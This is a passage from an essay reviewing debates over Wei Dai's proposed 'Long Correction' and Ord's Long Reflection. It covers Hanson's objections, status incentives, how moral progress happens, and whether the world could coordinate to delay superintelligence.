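Another critic thought Dai was wrong to treat morality as a research problem. He argued that tribes with rules such as "don't kill members of your own tribe" survived and tribes without them died out. Much later, philosophers tried to summarise the surviving rules in general theories. Any general theory of rules with such a messy history will have exceptions, so in his view the failures of moral theories don't show that humans lack something they need. The critic admitted that this explains where the rules came from but not what anyone ought to do. He still thought Dai should replace his broad complaint with a short list of questions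 that people must answer before doing anything irreversible.

That is a useful demand, and Dai could meet part of it with the list of open problems he posted in 2025. But the inherited rules help least with the questions that worry him most, such as how to treat software minds, because no tribe's survival ever depended on the answer.

The same critic defended the status competition, arguing that societies may give philosophers little status because doing things usually achieves more than theorising. A society that honoured theorists above everyone else might get little done. Status is also what motivates most people to act. Even undeserved respect for institutions helps hold society together, so a campaign to correct it might bring the institutions down without making anyone think more clearly.

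Dai wonders why effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, have no strategy for using status, though he suspects that discussing it openly might make people less altruistic. A reader told him about the writer Rutger Bregman's School for Moral Ambition, which recruits students from elite universities by presenting good works as the prestigious choice. LessWrong is another example. Dai has written that people there gain status by pointing out careless thinking, and he cited his own repeated criticisms of Yudkowsky and academic philosophers. So competition for status can reward careful philosophy, at least in a small community that chose its members partly for liking it.

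One commenter argued that changed incentives explain the progress on which Dai bases his hope, and that people themselves have not become better. Machines made it easier for the rich to do without slaves, and cameras made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. The commenter's evidence was that most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it.

If this is right, moral progress may depend on the technological progress that Dai wants to restrain. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* gives a related warning. People who misunderstand the world tend to fail at war, trade and engineering, so these activities teach habits of careful thought that can carry over into ethics. When an economy stops growing, people can get more only by taking it from each other, and they will use moral arguments to claim a bigger share. These arguments are strongest against a society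 that stops growing altogether, which neither Ord nor Dai proposes, but they are still a reason to doubt that people would do better philosophy in a quiet millennium than in a busy one.

### Hanson's criticism and Ord's answer

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the Long Reflection on the ground that irreversible change is normal. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argued that many small choices tend to go in the same direction and can add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to undo. A city can come to depend on cars, for example, without anyone deciding that it should. He thought that preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and that the result would deserve the name "world government".

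Hanson also expected that, if the pause kept people in a static society devoted to debating values for generations, many would come to think of that society as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Ord replied in the 2026 thread that this was a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning every new technology until people had proved it safe or finished reflecting. He said they wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy. His book supports him. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord compares the Long Reflection to the Renaissance, expects progress in most areas to continue, and says people could act before they had a final answer.

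That refutes the claim that the Long Reflection would allow only the changes needed for philosophical discussion, but it doesn't address gradual change. If ordinary technology keeps advancing, it will keep altering values and institutions, and there may never be a single decision for people to postpone. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggested forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything except extinction, so what counts as irreversible depends on how much money and effort they are willing to spend.

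One safeguard Ord suggests is requiring a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others. If the threshold were 80 per cent, just over a fifth of the population could block every such choice indefinitely, which is close to what Hanson fears. Dai's plan seems more exposed to this danger, because it has no clear finishing point and assumes that people are too ready to think they have finished. But it would require less than the static society Hanson describes, since people would only need to keep anyone from gaining the power to end moral progress.

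### Who would make everyone wait?

Waiting would give up very little of humanity's long-term potential. *The Precipice* estimates that humanity loses about one part in five billion of that potential each year as galaxies move out of reach. A 10,000-year delay would therefore lose about two parts in a million. By this measure, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by just 0.0002 percentage points.

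The tradeoff is different for people alive today, because someone who dies of a disease that a superintelligence could have cured gains nothing from a better future for the galaxy. Stocker asked how anyone could expect 500 generations to make sacrifices for descendants further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. One of Dai's readers thought that campaigners for a pause might have to offer a specific deal, in which people restrict new frontier AI but keep using existing models to improve medicine and raise living standards. That would reduce what people lose by waiting, though probably not to zero.

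Rivalry makes waiting harder still. If the first group to explore the galaxy can expect a great reward, it has a selfish reason not to wait. Once others know this, they expect the reflection to fail and have less reason to wait. Stocker concluded that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion was less pessimistic and could imagine the American and Chinese governments agreeing, after a global catastrophe, to slow AI for decades. But another pointed out that people will probably have settled the question of powerful AI within a century or two, so a reflection lasting several centuries may come too late to affect it.

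The critic who defended status thought that large-scale coordination was the real bottleneck. Dai had mentioned it only in a parenthesis, among the problems he left off his list. The critic is right about timing, because nobody can carry out a long correction while rivals are racing to build superintelligence. Overconfident, status-seeking people can sometimes sign and enforce a treaty, as they have on testing nuclear weapons, though the flaws Dai lists may help explain why such treaties are rare. Commenters also objected to the name "The Long Correction", which they thought sounded Orwellian or reminded them of prisons. Dai wanted a slightly negative name to reflect humanity's very flawed starting point.

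Another reader proposed the smaller goal of preventing mistakes that nobody can undo, such as an AI takeover, which might be much easier than improving human nature. The reader argued that people and societies learn by trial and error, so they should correct their other errors by default if those errors stay small and slow enough to survive. This fits well with Dai's own reason for hope, since the progress he relies on happened without anyone first agreeing on a list of flaws. Dai would presumably reply that people can't correct a philosophical mistake they don't recognise, however long they live with it.
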